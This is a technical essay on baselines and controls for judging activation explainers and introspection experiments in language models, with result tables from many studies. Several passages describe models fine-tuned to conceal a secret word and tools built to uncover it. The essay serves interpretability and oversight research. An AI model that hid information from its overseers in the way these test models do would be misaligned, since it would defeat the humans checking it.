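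Some explainers can't take a zero vector. Natural language autoencoders, for example, divide each activation by its length before processing it, which is impossible when the length is zero. The experimenter can instead average the test activations, rescale the average to the usual length, and insert this mean vector for every feature. Activations from one layer tend to share a large common component, and an explainer might respond only to that. If it scores higher with the correct activations than with their mean, it has used something that differs between activations. This control adds little when the common component has already been removed. Pepper and colleagues subtract the mean from their Wikipedia activations, so the average of what remains is close to zero.

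### Does the bias account for 85 percent of the improvement?

Pepper and colleagues call b a default interpretation prior and credit it with about 85 percent of their best adapter's improvement. It is tempting to read this as the share that an explainer could earn by guessing. Their loss table doesn't support that reading. These are the relevant rows, where UVᵀ is a low-rank map, meaning one that reduces each vector to a few numbers before expanding it again:

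| Adapter | Formula | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | h | 4.834 |
| Scale only | αh | 4.543 |
| Low-rank map (rank 4) and bias | UVᵀh + b | 2.002 |
| Scale and bias | αh + b | 1.787 |
| Scale, low-rank map (rank 64) and bias | αh + UVᵀh + b | 1.619 |

Adding b to the scaled vector lowers the loss by 4.543 − 1.787 = 2.756, about 86 percent of the total improvement of 4.834 − 1.619 = 3.215. But the vector is already present when b is added, so the 2.756 combines the gain from better guessing with the gain from helping the model use the vector. A row for b alone would separate the two effects, but the table doesn't have one.

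The rank-4 adapter passes on only four numbers about each feature, plus b. An adapter with b alone is the special case in which those four numbers have no effect, so it could hardly reach a loss below the rank-4 row's 2.002. Guessing can therefore account for at most about 88 percent of the improvement, and possibly far less. Even at 88 percent, the vector would still lower the loss by 0.38 per token, which makes a ten-token label about 46 times as probable.

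Some of what b learns is also trivial. Pepper and colleagues end every training label with a closing quotation mark and an end-of-turn marker, so an adapter can lower the loss just by teaching the model to stop in the right place, without helping it guess anything about the feature.

By the same calculation on their other loss tables, b accounts for 80 percent of the improvement for Wikipedia topics, 96 percent for a large SAE on Gemma-2-9B and 99.9 percent for a smaller one. The Wikipedia figure is the most useful because the same kind of adapter also has a retrieval score. With six candidates per topic, αh + b found the correct topic for 79.4 percent of held-out topics, compared with 1.3 percent for the untrained method. Six descriptions that were the same for every topic could match at most six of the 49,637 topics. So b can account for 80 percent of the improvement in loss even when guessing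 contributes almost nothing to the retrieval score.

In another experiment, Pepper and colleagues separated the form of a description from its content. They converted a set of SAE labels to capitals, trained a new adapter αh + b on them, and used it to describe 1,000 features at six scales. A feature's vector gives the model no reason to write in capitals, so the frequency of capitals shows how strongly b shapes the text.

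| Scale of the vector | Descriptions in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

At scale 1.3, nearly every description was in capitals, yet the hit rate was close to its peak. Evidently the constant term can control the format while the vector supplies much of the content. For the event-handler feature, the description at this scale was "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING". At scale 0.5 it was "THE ASSISTANT IS EXPLAINING HOW TO USE A NEW CONCEPT OR FEATURE", and at 5.5 the model defined a preposition. The capitals did little harm, since with the best of six descriptions per feature, this adapter had a hit rate of 60.7 percent, compared with 61.8 percent for one trained on ordinary labels.

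Scale 0.5 is close to a zero-vector control, and the hit rate there is 12.6 percent, less than a third of its peak. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that guessing provides 85 percent of a description's quality. But 12.6 percent isn't a proper blind score, because some of the vector still gets through at scale 0.5, and a constant description chosen for its hit rate might score higher.

An adapter with the wrong prior beat the untrained method on Llama-3.1-8B but did worse than it on Gemma-2-9B. On Llama, the Wikipedia adapter αh + b was not trained on SAE labels, and its constant term leads to Russian composers. Its descriptions of Goodfire SAE features still had a hit rate of 47.0 percent, compared with 36.4 percent for the untrained method and 59.2 percent for the adapter trained on those labels. Nearly half of the improvement therefore did not depend on learning how SAE labels are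 worded. On Gemma, the Wikipedia adapter scored 17.1 percent, compared with 28.5 percent for the untrained method.

### Random vectors are too easy to beat

The random control replaces the real activation with a vector of the same length whose entries are drawn from a normal distribution. A matched score above this baseline shows that the score depends on more than a strong signal at the placeholder. It shows little else, because random vectors are unlike the explainer's normal inputs.

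In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given feature is typically about 1/64, so a random vector doesn't closely resemble any feature. Real vectors may also occupy only a small part of the space. Pepper and colleagues found that about 200 dimensions contain more than 90 percent of the variance of their Wikipedia vectors. A random vector has only about 5 percent of its squared length in those dimensions, so an adapter trained on Wikipedia vectors has had no training on inputs like it. The description may then be nonsense, which scores lower than a sensible guess.

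The mismatch is probably smaller for SAE features, whose directions span nearly the whole space. A fairer test draws noise with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors, so that the noise falls in the same part of the space. Even then, doing better with real vectors than with noise shows only that the explainer responds to them differently, which could be a response to real vectors in general.

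### Shuffling across all features

In the shuffled control, the explainer receives real vectors, but the experimenter permutes them so that no feature keeps its own. The explainer generates a description from each vector, and the experimenter scores that description against the feature the vector was reassigned to. Shuffling does not change the set of vectors or the overall mix of descriptions, so a gap between the matched and shuffled scores must come from the pairing.

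If each feature has only one description, the shuffled run needs no new descriptions, because the experimenter can score the existing ones against the wrong features. If the matched run picks the best of six candidates, the shuffled run has to pick the best again, using the candidates' scores on the wrong feature.

Pepper and colleagues don't report a shuffled score, but *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports one for the autoencoders of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen and 93 with Gemma, a language model wrote short true accounts of the conversation and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two claims changed. A judge model then read the autoencoder's explanation of one activation from the conversation and picked the account that fitted it. The score A is the share of false versions that rank below the true one, so chance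 is 0.5. For the shuffled score, the judge instead read the explanation for the next conversation in the list.

This blind score was higher than chance. The judge still scored 0.60 when it read the full transcript of the wrong conversation. The false versions were all edits of the true one, and such edits can let a judge identify the true version without any evidence. In a forced-choice test, the blind score is known in advance only if each alternative was equally likely to be the right answer. When the alternatives are edits of the right answer, the experimenter has to measure the blind score.

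The study reports each gain as a share of the largest gain possible, given a maximum score of 1, so a rise from 0.56 to 0.615 counts as 12 percent. With the autoencoder's explanations, the judge's gain was 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. Replacing the explanation with an activation oracle's answer gave 19 percent. The logit lens, which converts an activation directly into a list of likely next words, gave at most 7 percent.

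The explanations did much better when the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. For Qwen, the gains on that task were 58 to 74 percent. The explanations clearly depend on their activations, since they identify the right conversation among several, but they contain much less of the detail that separates a true account from a close but false one.

### Shuffling within a group

Shuffling vectors across all features can make an explainer look better than it is. If every code feature is given the vector of a feature about food or history, an explainer that only recognises code will lose most of its score and appear to have read the vectors well. Experimenters can prevent this by grouping related features and shuffling vectors only within each group.

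As an invented example, suppose the matched score is 60, a shuffle across all features gives 25, and a shuffle within topics gives 45. Of the 35-point activation gain, 20 points come from recognising the topic and 15 from telling features within a topic apart. A larger model with a gain of 45, but still only 15 points within topics, would be better at recognising topics but no better at telling apart the features within them. The 51 features that share the code-snippet label are a natural group for the within-topic shuffle.

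Shuffling within layers matters when one explainer covers several layers. Pepper and colleagues trained a single adapter on vectors from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, without telling it which layer each vector came from, and it matched 32 adapters trained on one layer each. Features in early layers often respond to single words, while those in later layers respond to a wider range of inputs. An explainer that could recognise the layer might guess "a specific word" for early features and something more abstract for late ones. An explainer might also recognise that a feature activates often and give a broad description. Shuffling within frequency bands removes the advantage of guessing this way.

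Bauer and colleagues include a particularly strict swap, called "Not Just Reading Tokens", in their tests of activation oracles. They take activations from identical tokens in different preceding contexts and check whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only recovers the words at those positions would give the same answer each time. They report a significant improvement on this test and consider it relatively clean. A changed answer shows that the oracle uses the context stored in the activation, but researchers still have to check that the answer is correct.

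### Removing part of the vector

Removing the whole vector can't show whether the explainer read it well or took a weak hint from it and filled in the rest from its own knowledge, but removing only part of it sometimes can. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a test with analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". The experimenters add the activations for "king" and "woman", subtract the one for "man", and check whether the autoencoder's description of the result mentions "queen".

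The autoencoder's description of the combined vector mentioned the target word in 80 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the model. But one of the added words may suggest the answer by itself. For example, an explainer that detects Baghdad in the vector can mention Iraq without decoding anything about countries. The experimenters therefore also had the autoencoder describe the added word's activation alone, and kept only the analogies where the target never came up. In 77 to 82 percent of those, the description of the combined vector still mentioned the target.

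The result was less favourable with activations from a later token, the one that opens the assistant's turn. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate at that token was 73.5 percent on all analogies and 39.8 percent on the restricted set, so association probably explains part of its success. A similar test for SAE features would replace the event-handler vector with one for "programming" and count how often the explainer still describes event handlers.

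### When the wrong vector does worse than a guess

Shuffling activations at test time has a weakness that particularly affects comparisons between model sizes. An explainer that reads vectors well will accurately describe the wrong vector, so its explanation will be wrong in detail and might score lower than a bland guess.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, hosted by Carl Reiner. A verbalizer might produce only "an award ceremony was held", which is true but too generic. If a shuffle gives the explainer the vector for a football report instead, a good explainer names the teams and scores zero against the awards text, while the generic sentence would have earned some credit for the general topic.

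In another invented example, the matched score is 70, the shuffled score is 5, and the best bland description scores 25. Subtracting the shuffled score gives a gain of 65, but an explainer with no vector could have scored 25, so the gain over that explainer is 45. If a larger model writes more specific descriptions, its shuffled score may fall further, and its gain would then appear to grow even if its matched score and ability to guess stayed the same.

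Log-loss makes the problem worse. Suppose the explainer gives a label a probability of 0.10 with the correct vector, 0.01 with no vector, and 0.001 with a wrong vector that makes it confident in a different label. The correct vector's gain is log 10, or 2.3, over no vector and log 100, or 4.6, over the wrong one. The extra 2.3 only reflects the explainer's confidence in a wrong answer.

The remedy is to search for the best constant description as well. The experimenter collects candidates, such as the most common labels, the zero-vector output and a few broad phrases, scores each one on a held-out set of features, and uses the highest-scoring one to describe every test feature. If the matched run has six candidates per feature, the blind run needs six constants, and the search must use the same scorer.

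A generic guess can be hard to beat when the scorer rewards being right more than being informative. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a judge reward true claims in an autoencoder's descriptions and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, so they limited the reward to a short final phase. An explainer rewarded this way moves towards giving the same description for every activation, and its score can rise as a result.

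Repeated outputs are a warning sign that is easy to count. Zhao and colleagues report the share of outputs that are identical to the output for another input, and it was never above 0.4 percent for their own verbalizers. These verbalizers therefore don't give the same sentence for every input, but they could still be producing many differently worded guesses. A repeated output may also be correct, if two features respond to the same thing.

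### Training on shuffled pairs

Unlike a constant description, a second explainer trained on mismatched pairs can vary its wording and learn the labels' style and frequency. To train it, the experimenter permutes the labels among the training vectors and keeps the original settings, then tests it on held-out features with their correct vectors and labels. The explainer sees every label as often as before, but because the pairing is random, nothing it learns about a training vector helps with a new one.

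The idea goes back to 2019, when John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. If a probe's selectivity is low, much of its accuracy on the real task may come from memorisation.

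After training on shuffled pairs, the score on held-out features estimates the blind score, which is how well learned guessing alone can do. The score on the training pairs measures memorisation, as in Hewitt and Liang's test. Pepper and colleagues' largest adapter, with 16.8 million parameters, reached a loss of 0.64 on its SAE-feature training data but only 1.743 on held-out data, and they compare it to a lookup table. It could probably memorise many random labels too. Their adapter αh + b, with 4,097 parameters, had almost no gap between training and held-out loss.

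Memorisation can also spoil the control, because an explainer that has memorised random pairs may give each new vector a confident but unrelated label and so score below a plain guess, as happens with shuffling at test time. The experimenter should therefore stop training when the loss on a separate set of held-out features is lowest. A simpler alternative is to train with the same zero vector for every label, which leaves no pairs to memorise. For the adapter αh + b, this means training only b, and it would supply the row missing from Pepper and colleagues' table.

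The best constant and the explainer trained without useful vectors can still get different blind scores, because training rewards probable labels and the most probable label doesn't always earn the most partial credit. It is safest to run both at each model size, along with the shuffles, and subtract the highest blind score. The control should be chosen on a separate set of features, since taking the highest of several noisy scores on the test set would overstate how much of the score comes from guessing.

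### What the wrong answers reveal

An explainer's wrong answers can show what it guesses, even without a separate control. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought and what it was about. They varied the layer and strength of the injection, running 61,575 trials with Qwen and 26,272 with Llama. Neither model reported an injection in any of the 80 trials without one.

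When a concept was injected, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9 percent of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, and named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent. For Llama, the highest rates were 31.7 and 12.9 percent. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8 percent) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. "Dog" came second for Qwen and third for Llama.

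Most of the models' wrong guesses were the same few words. If the models had partly read the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, for example "boat" for an injected "ship". Even without "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts, and Llama's leaned the same way. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and then fall back on a default.

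A control without an injection would not have revealed this default. With the same prompt and no injection, Qwen's probability for "apple" did not exceed 0.014 percent at any layer. When Lederman and Mahowald just asked it to name a word, the probability was 97 percent. Llama's probability for "apple" in reply to the same request was only 0.01 percent, and "cloud" was more likely, yet "apple" was its most common wrong guess under injection. So a model may guess differently when it receives a disruptive vector than when it receives none, which is another reason not to rely on the zero vector alone.

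The correct answers must depend on the injected vector, even if the errors were guesses. "Apple" was not among the 821 concepts, so guessing it was never correct, and any other constant answer would be right about once in 821 trials. But an injected vector also makes a model more likely to talk about its concept, so the model could name the concept without recognising it. Three further experiments by Lederman and Mahowald favour this explanation.

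- They replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the name of the concept. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1 to 23.8 percent. Its detection rate never rose by more than 11.4 points at any layer.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen's detection rate changed little, but at layers 50 to 90 it mentioned the concept much less often. At layers 20 to 40 there was no significant difference.
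- They recorded when the concept appeared in the answer. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35, as if the vector needed time to push the answer away from the default.

The early-layer results in the second experiment do not rule out some actual recognition. In concurrent work, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that information about the concept persists after the injection stops. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the model may carry this information without being able to report it.

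Detection also needs controls. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself, which suggests a tendency to answer yes to such questions. This tendency was weaker at layer 30, but even there Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 percent of its answers at one strength, and agreed in 16.3 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rate in the main experiment was higher than either. Random vectors would be useful here, because if detection doesn't depend on the content, a model should detect them about as often as it detects concepts.

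*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a false-positive matrix to turn such errors into a blind score for each answer. The experiment uses sets of 20 models, each fine-tuned to conceal a different secret word. The autoencoder describes how a fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original's, and the experimenters count how often each secret word appears in each model's descriptions. The diagonal of the matrix contains the matched scores, for each model's own secret word. The other cells contain the scores for the 19 wrong words, which amounts to a complete shuffle.

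Most of those cells were close to zero. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, at least one of four sampled descriptions mentioned "book" in 40 percent of the cases where the secret was another word. "Song" was also a common error. The high hit rates for these two words are therefore weak evidence of reading, and an average over all 20 words would hide the problem. Comparing each word's matched rate with the error rates in its own column corrects for this.

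The experimenters repeated this check after training the autoencoder further with a reward for naming the secret word. For Qwen, correct mentions of words left out of that training rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent, while wrong mentions mostly stayed below 2 percent. Most of that rise depends on the activations. However, the autoencoder also began to mention "snow" for several other models, in up to 12.6 percent of descriptions. For Gemma-3-12B, correct mentions rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent.

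With a smaller reward, the training mostly taught a constant answer. Nearly every description for Qwen then referred to a secret or a guessing game, and accuracy at naming the concealed word showed little lasting improvement. These descriptions would have scored almost perfectly on detecting concealment. Swapping vectors among the 20 models couldn't show whether the descriptions depended on the vectors, because all 20 models conceal a word and the score would be the same either way. Testing this would require vectors from fine-tuned models that don't conceal anything.

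## Baselines that read the text but not the activation

An explainer can beat every blind control and still reveal nothing about the target except what it was reading. Suppose the target processes a text about the United States, and a researcher gives the explainer the resulting activation and asks for the country's currency. The target may have already retrieved "dollar", which the explainer then finds in the activation. Or the explainer may recover only the country from the activation and supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. Shuffling can't distinguish these cases, because an activation from a text about Japan would change the answer to "yen" in both. But in the second case, the activation has revealed only what the text was about, which the researcher already knew.

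A text-only baseline measures how far the text alone would go. A model gets the target's input text and the same question, but no activations. Its average score, T(N), can be far above the blind score B(N), as in this invented example:

| Model size | Matched score M | Blind score B | Text-only score T | M − B | M − T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 50 | 20 | 45 | 30 | 5 |
| 70B | 75 | 25 | 76 | 50 | −1 |

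The activation gain, M − B, rises by 20 points, but this is no evidence that the larger model learned more about the target, because it would have scored just as well from the text alone. Larger models know more facts and draw better inferences from what they read, so this confound tends to grow with size.

The problem mainly concerns activations taken from a particular text. An SAE feature's decoder vector doesn't come from any single text, so an explainer can't recover an input text from it. For such a vector, the closest equivalent to a text-only baseline is an ordinary label written from example passages, though selecting those passages still requires activations.

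### Answering without the activation

Several tests from the early work on verbalization do not require activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined six tasks from earlier research. In each task, the model must give a fact about something in the text, such as a country's currency or the constellation that contains a star. They compared three ways of answering: a verbalizer trained on LatentQA, which received the activations of every token in the text; Patchscopes, which received one activation and involved no training; and the same language model without fine-tuning, given the text and the question.

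They also tested whether activations contain enough of the text to answer from. For this, they trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
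| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For Ministral-8B, the text-only baseline did best, with an average of 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the trained verbalizer and 0.27 for Patchscopes. Patchscopes scored lowest even though it produced one answer for each layer of the verbalizer and was counted as correct if any of those answers was right.

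The two methods tied on average on Llama but differed on individual tasks. The trained verbalizer was significantly better on both athlete tasks, and the text-only baseline was significantly better on the food task. The scoring may explain the athlete results, because an answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens. Training on LatentQA teaches short answers, while an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens on an introduction. In any case, the averages give no evidence that the verbalizer needed Llama's internal processing.

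The last column shows that the reconstructed text kept almost everything needed to answer these questions. A single token's activation preserved much less. Answers from the best reconstruction then averaged 0.31, but Patchscopes scored only 0.10 when limited to one layer and one answer. These results show that a verbalizer could work by recovering the text and answering from it, but not that it does.

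In the cross-family test, Ministral was trained to read Llama's activations. Its average accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.64 when Llama read its own. Ministral scored 0.68 from text on the same tasks, so it knew most of the answers but couldn't extract the subject of the question from Llama's activations. A low score for an outside model therefore doesn't establish privileged access, because it may only mean that the translation between the two models failed.

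Millicent Li and colleagues also gave the target and the verbalizer different knowledge, and found that the answers mostly reflected the verbalizer's knowledge. All their models had about 8 billion parameters, and the researchers left the effect of scale to future work.

### Predicting hidden states from the input

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel make a similar argument in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, which sets two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning the model has access to its own states that an observer with only the input lacks. The second is second-order computation, meaning the report comes from a representation of the model's own processing. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal states but isn't introspecting on them. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is unusually long,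 which could be very accurate without monitoring anything in the relevant sense.

They first reexamined a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which Llama models appeared to predict their own hidden states. Ji-An and colleagues ran a model on short descriptions of everyday behavior, some of it unethical, and measured how far each hidden state lay along a chosen direction. They divided the values into two bins, showed the model several hundred sentences labeled with their bins, and asked it to label new sentences. Since the bins came from hidden states, correct answers looked like introspection.

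Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the average word embedding of each sentence, taken before any layer of the model had processed it. When the direction was a principal component (one along which the hidden states vary most), this classifier was at least as accurate as the model given the same number of examples. The result was similar for the 8B and 70B models.

Singh and colleagues used a different control for the directions that Ji-An and colleagues had fitted to the ethics labels, shuffling the labels before fitting to break the connection with ethics. The model's accuracy then fell to roughly what it would get by always choosing the more common bin. This control is less conclusive, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from examples even for a model with some access to its hidden states. Another concern was that the original setup had fewer examples than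 dimensions, but the result held for a Qwen model with enough examples.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran another test, on conflicts between facts a model learned in training and false statements in its prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict, in three categories, how strongly its own hidden states represented each answer. Llama-3-70B was correct 46 percent of the time for the true answer and 54 percent for the false one. A linear classifier given only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" got 50 and 55 percent. Singh and colleagues suspect that it used something as simple as how common the names are. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, which had 450 training examples while the model had only 30 in its prompt, but it still shows that such scores don't require access to hidden states.

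### Injected thoughts and misleading prompts

Concept injection meets the first condition by design. The text is the same whether or not the experimenter injects anything, so a text-only baseline would perform at chance. Singh and colleagues therefore tested what the models detect by adding "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up constantly, but the experimenters left its activations unchanged.

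With only two answers available, models often called these trials injections. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 48.5 percent of gaslight trials and in only 10.9 percent of real injections. It never did so in normal trials. Singh and colleagues then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With a conversational version of the instructions, the models answered as follows:

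| Model | What happened | Said "nothing" | Said "injection" | Said "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Injection | 39.6% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gaslight prompt | 32.2% | 30.1% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Gaslight prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Injection | 91.2% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Gaslight prompt | 100% | 0% | 0% |

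Singh and colleagues conclude that the models respond to something unusual without identifying its source. The larger Llama seems to have some ability to distinguish between sources, since it answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real one. But when it detected a real injection, it named the prompt as the source almost as often. It also performed near chance with differently worded instructions, and Qwen2.5-72B detected almost nothing, so the table is weak evidence for an effect of size.

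A yes-bias can also distort comparisons between model sizes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injecting a concept into Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to say yes to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. The increase was large enough to explain all its apparent detections of injected concepts. Lindsey had asked Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 similar control questions and found no such increase. If the bias disappears in larger models, its absence could explain part of any change in detection rates with size. Lindsey's control rules out a general tendency to say yes, but it doesn't rule out the models confusing injections with unusual prompts.

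That confusion may sometimes be a problem with reporting. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injected concepts into models that process images as well as text. Under one prompt, a model reported no injections until the experimenters added a second vector that encourages such reports. It then reported an injection in 80 percent of trials and correctly reported the injected concept in 38.7 percent, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. Under a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, the same vector barely helped, and in 49 percent of trials the model listed the injected concept among the things it saw in the picture. A model that fails to name a concept's source may therefore still have information about that source. Singh and colleagues accept a version of this point. They think training could probably teach models to separate the two kinds of trial, and they claim only that existing results don't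 demonstrate introspection.

### The text inversion objection

One concern about activation oracles is that they merely recover the text, which is called text inversion. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, point out that about 600,000 of an oracle's roughly one million training examples involve identifying words near the activation. This gives the oracle plenty of practice at reconstructing nearby text.

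One of their tests kept the tokens the same and changed the context. They collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", which Qwen3-32B had written both when solving complete problems and when solving problems that lacked necessary information. The oracle received only the phrase's activations. It classified both versions the same way in 53 of the 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing.

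The oracle did better at explaining why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, but much of its success came from the text. About 10 percent of its answers were specific and correct, and half of those remained after Jakkli and colleagues removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. They then edited earlier steps in the reasoning while keeping the tokens at the tested position identical. In one case, the model had checked a multiplication with an algebraic identity, and the edit changed this to checking the last digit. The oracle updated its answer correctly, but the words "units digit" appeared right before the tested tokens. Every correct update in the 15 edited examples repeated a nearby keyword.

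The oracle's own knowledge is a confound here too. When Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles what Qwen was concealing about politically censored topics, an oracle without activations sometimes revealed more than one that had them. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends a no-activation run as a standard check for this reason. It also reports some successes, such as an oracle detecting that the experimenters had pushed a model towards pirate talk when the change was still too small for a reader of the output to notice.

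*Cycle consistent activation oracles* reports the same weakness in a model trained to reconstruct activations from its own descriptions. These descriptions were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

Researchers have tried to rule out guessing from the text by testing for information the text doesn't contain. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Its oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method.

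The cleanest comparison with a text-only reader is in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026). They made three copies of each of four base models, and fine-tuned each copy to conceal one word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They gave all three copies the same prompts, none of which contained any of the words, and used an autoencoder trained on the base model to describe the activations. The copy's own word appeared in the descriptions at 12 to 25 percent of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 percent. Text inversion can't produce this difference, because a text-only reader would get the same input for all three copies and would name any given word equally often for each. However, narrow fine-tuning on one secret may leave an unusually clear trace, so success here may not carry over to ordinary activations.

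Bauer and colleagues changed the training questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausible to answer from the model's activations on that part. This raised the oracle's chance-adjusted score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310. The method still relies on Sonnet to judge whether a question is hard to answer from the text, so a text-only baseline remains necessary.

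They also dispute how Jakkli and colleagues measured performance. On a task about detecting flattery of the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its AUROC was 0.83. It tended to answer "No" to everything but gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct. This is a good reason to avoid plain accuracy, but it doesn't refute the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues had reported an AUROC of only 0.60 on their own flattery test.

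Bauer and colleagues also reply that an oracle needs enough activations. On a task about abandoned reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last token's activation and 2.10 from the last 50, which beat Qwen3-8B with the full text. The larger window gives the oracle more of the model's processing but also more text to recover. Since Qwen3-8B already had all the text, the oracle's higher score makes it less likely that the oracle was only recovering text, provided Qwen3-8B had comparable training.

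### When a stronger reader needs only the text

The result of a text-only baseline can depend on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. Qwen received either the text or an autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight activations from it. Across 32 ways of phrasing the questions, Qwen was nearly always more accurate with the descriptions. Its activations evidently contained useful cues that it couldn't use when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better from the text alone than Qwen did with either input.

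Song and colleagues would compare the explainer with outside processes that need no more computation, which excludes Opus. By that standard, the descriptions may give Qwen an advantage, although generating them took extra computation and the autoencoder had extra training. Opus's result still shows that a good enough reader could get most of the information from the text. As a target model approaches Opus's level, descriptions of its activations may help it less, so M − T could shrink even while the explainer gets better at reading those activations.

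In an even stricter test, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from activations. For *Would this change your answer?*, they looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find out what had caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

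Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour of Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. It had either the transcript alone or the transcript plus an activation oracle, an autoencoder or SAE features. None of the three tools improved its predictions, and replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no difference. The tools changed some answers, but their helpful and misleading outputs cancelled out. The autoencoder's descriptions contained a causal claim for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

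The tools might have helped a weaker predictor, since Opus can infer a lot from a transcript. The activations may also contain little information about what a model would do with a different prompt. Either way, an accurate description can add nothing for someone who can read the transcript. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model with the full input would score highly on their tests of autoencoders, and they use the tests only to compare autoencoders with one another.

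### Running the baseline

The experimenter first has to decide which text the baseline gets. Jakkli and colleagues' results show how much this matters. A language model with just the tokens at the tested position explained none of 181 cases of abandoned reasoning, while one that also had the user's prompt explained 51. The main options are:

| What the baseline receives | What a higher explainer score rules out |
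|---|---|
| The question alone | The explainer answered from general knowledge |
| The tokens whose activations the explainer receives | Recovering those words was enough |
| All text up to and including those tokens | An equally capable reader could have inferred the answer from the text |
| Text reconstructed from the activations | Recovering the text from the vectors was enough |

The most important baseline reads the full text, because attention can bring information from any earlier token into an activation. That text should end at the last tested token unless the explainer also has access to later text. An explainer that does worse than this baseline may still have used the model's processing, since a single activation rarely preserves the whole text. In that case, a baseline that reads the reconstructed text is a fairer comparison, although it is too easy to beat if the reconstruction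 is poor.

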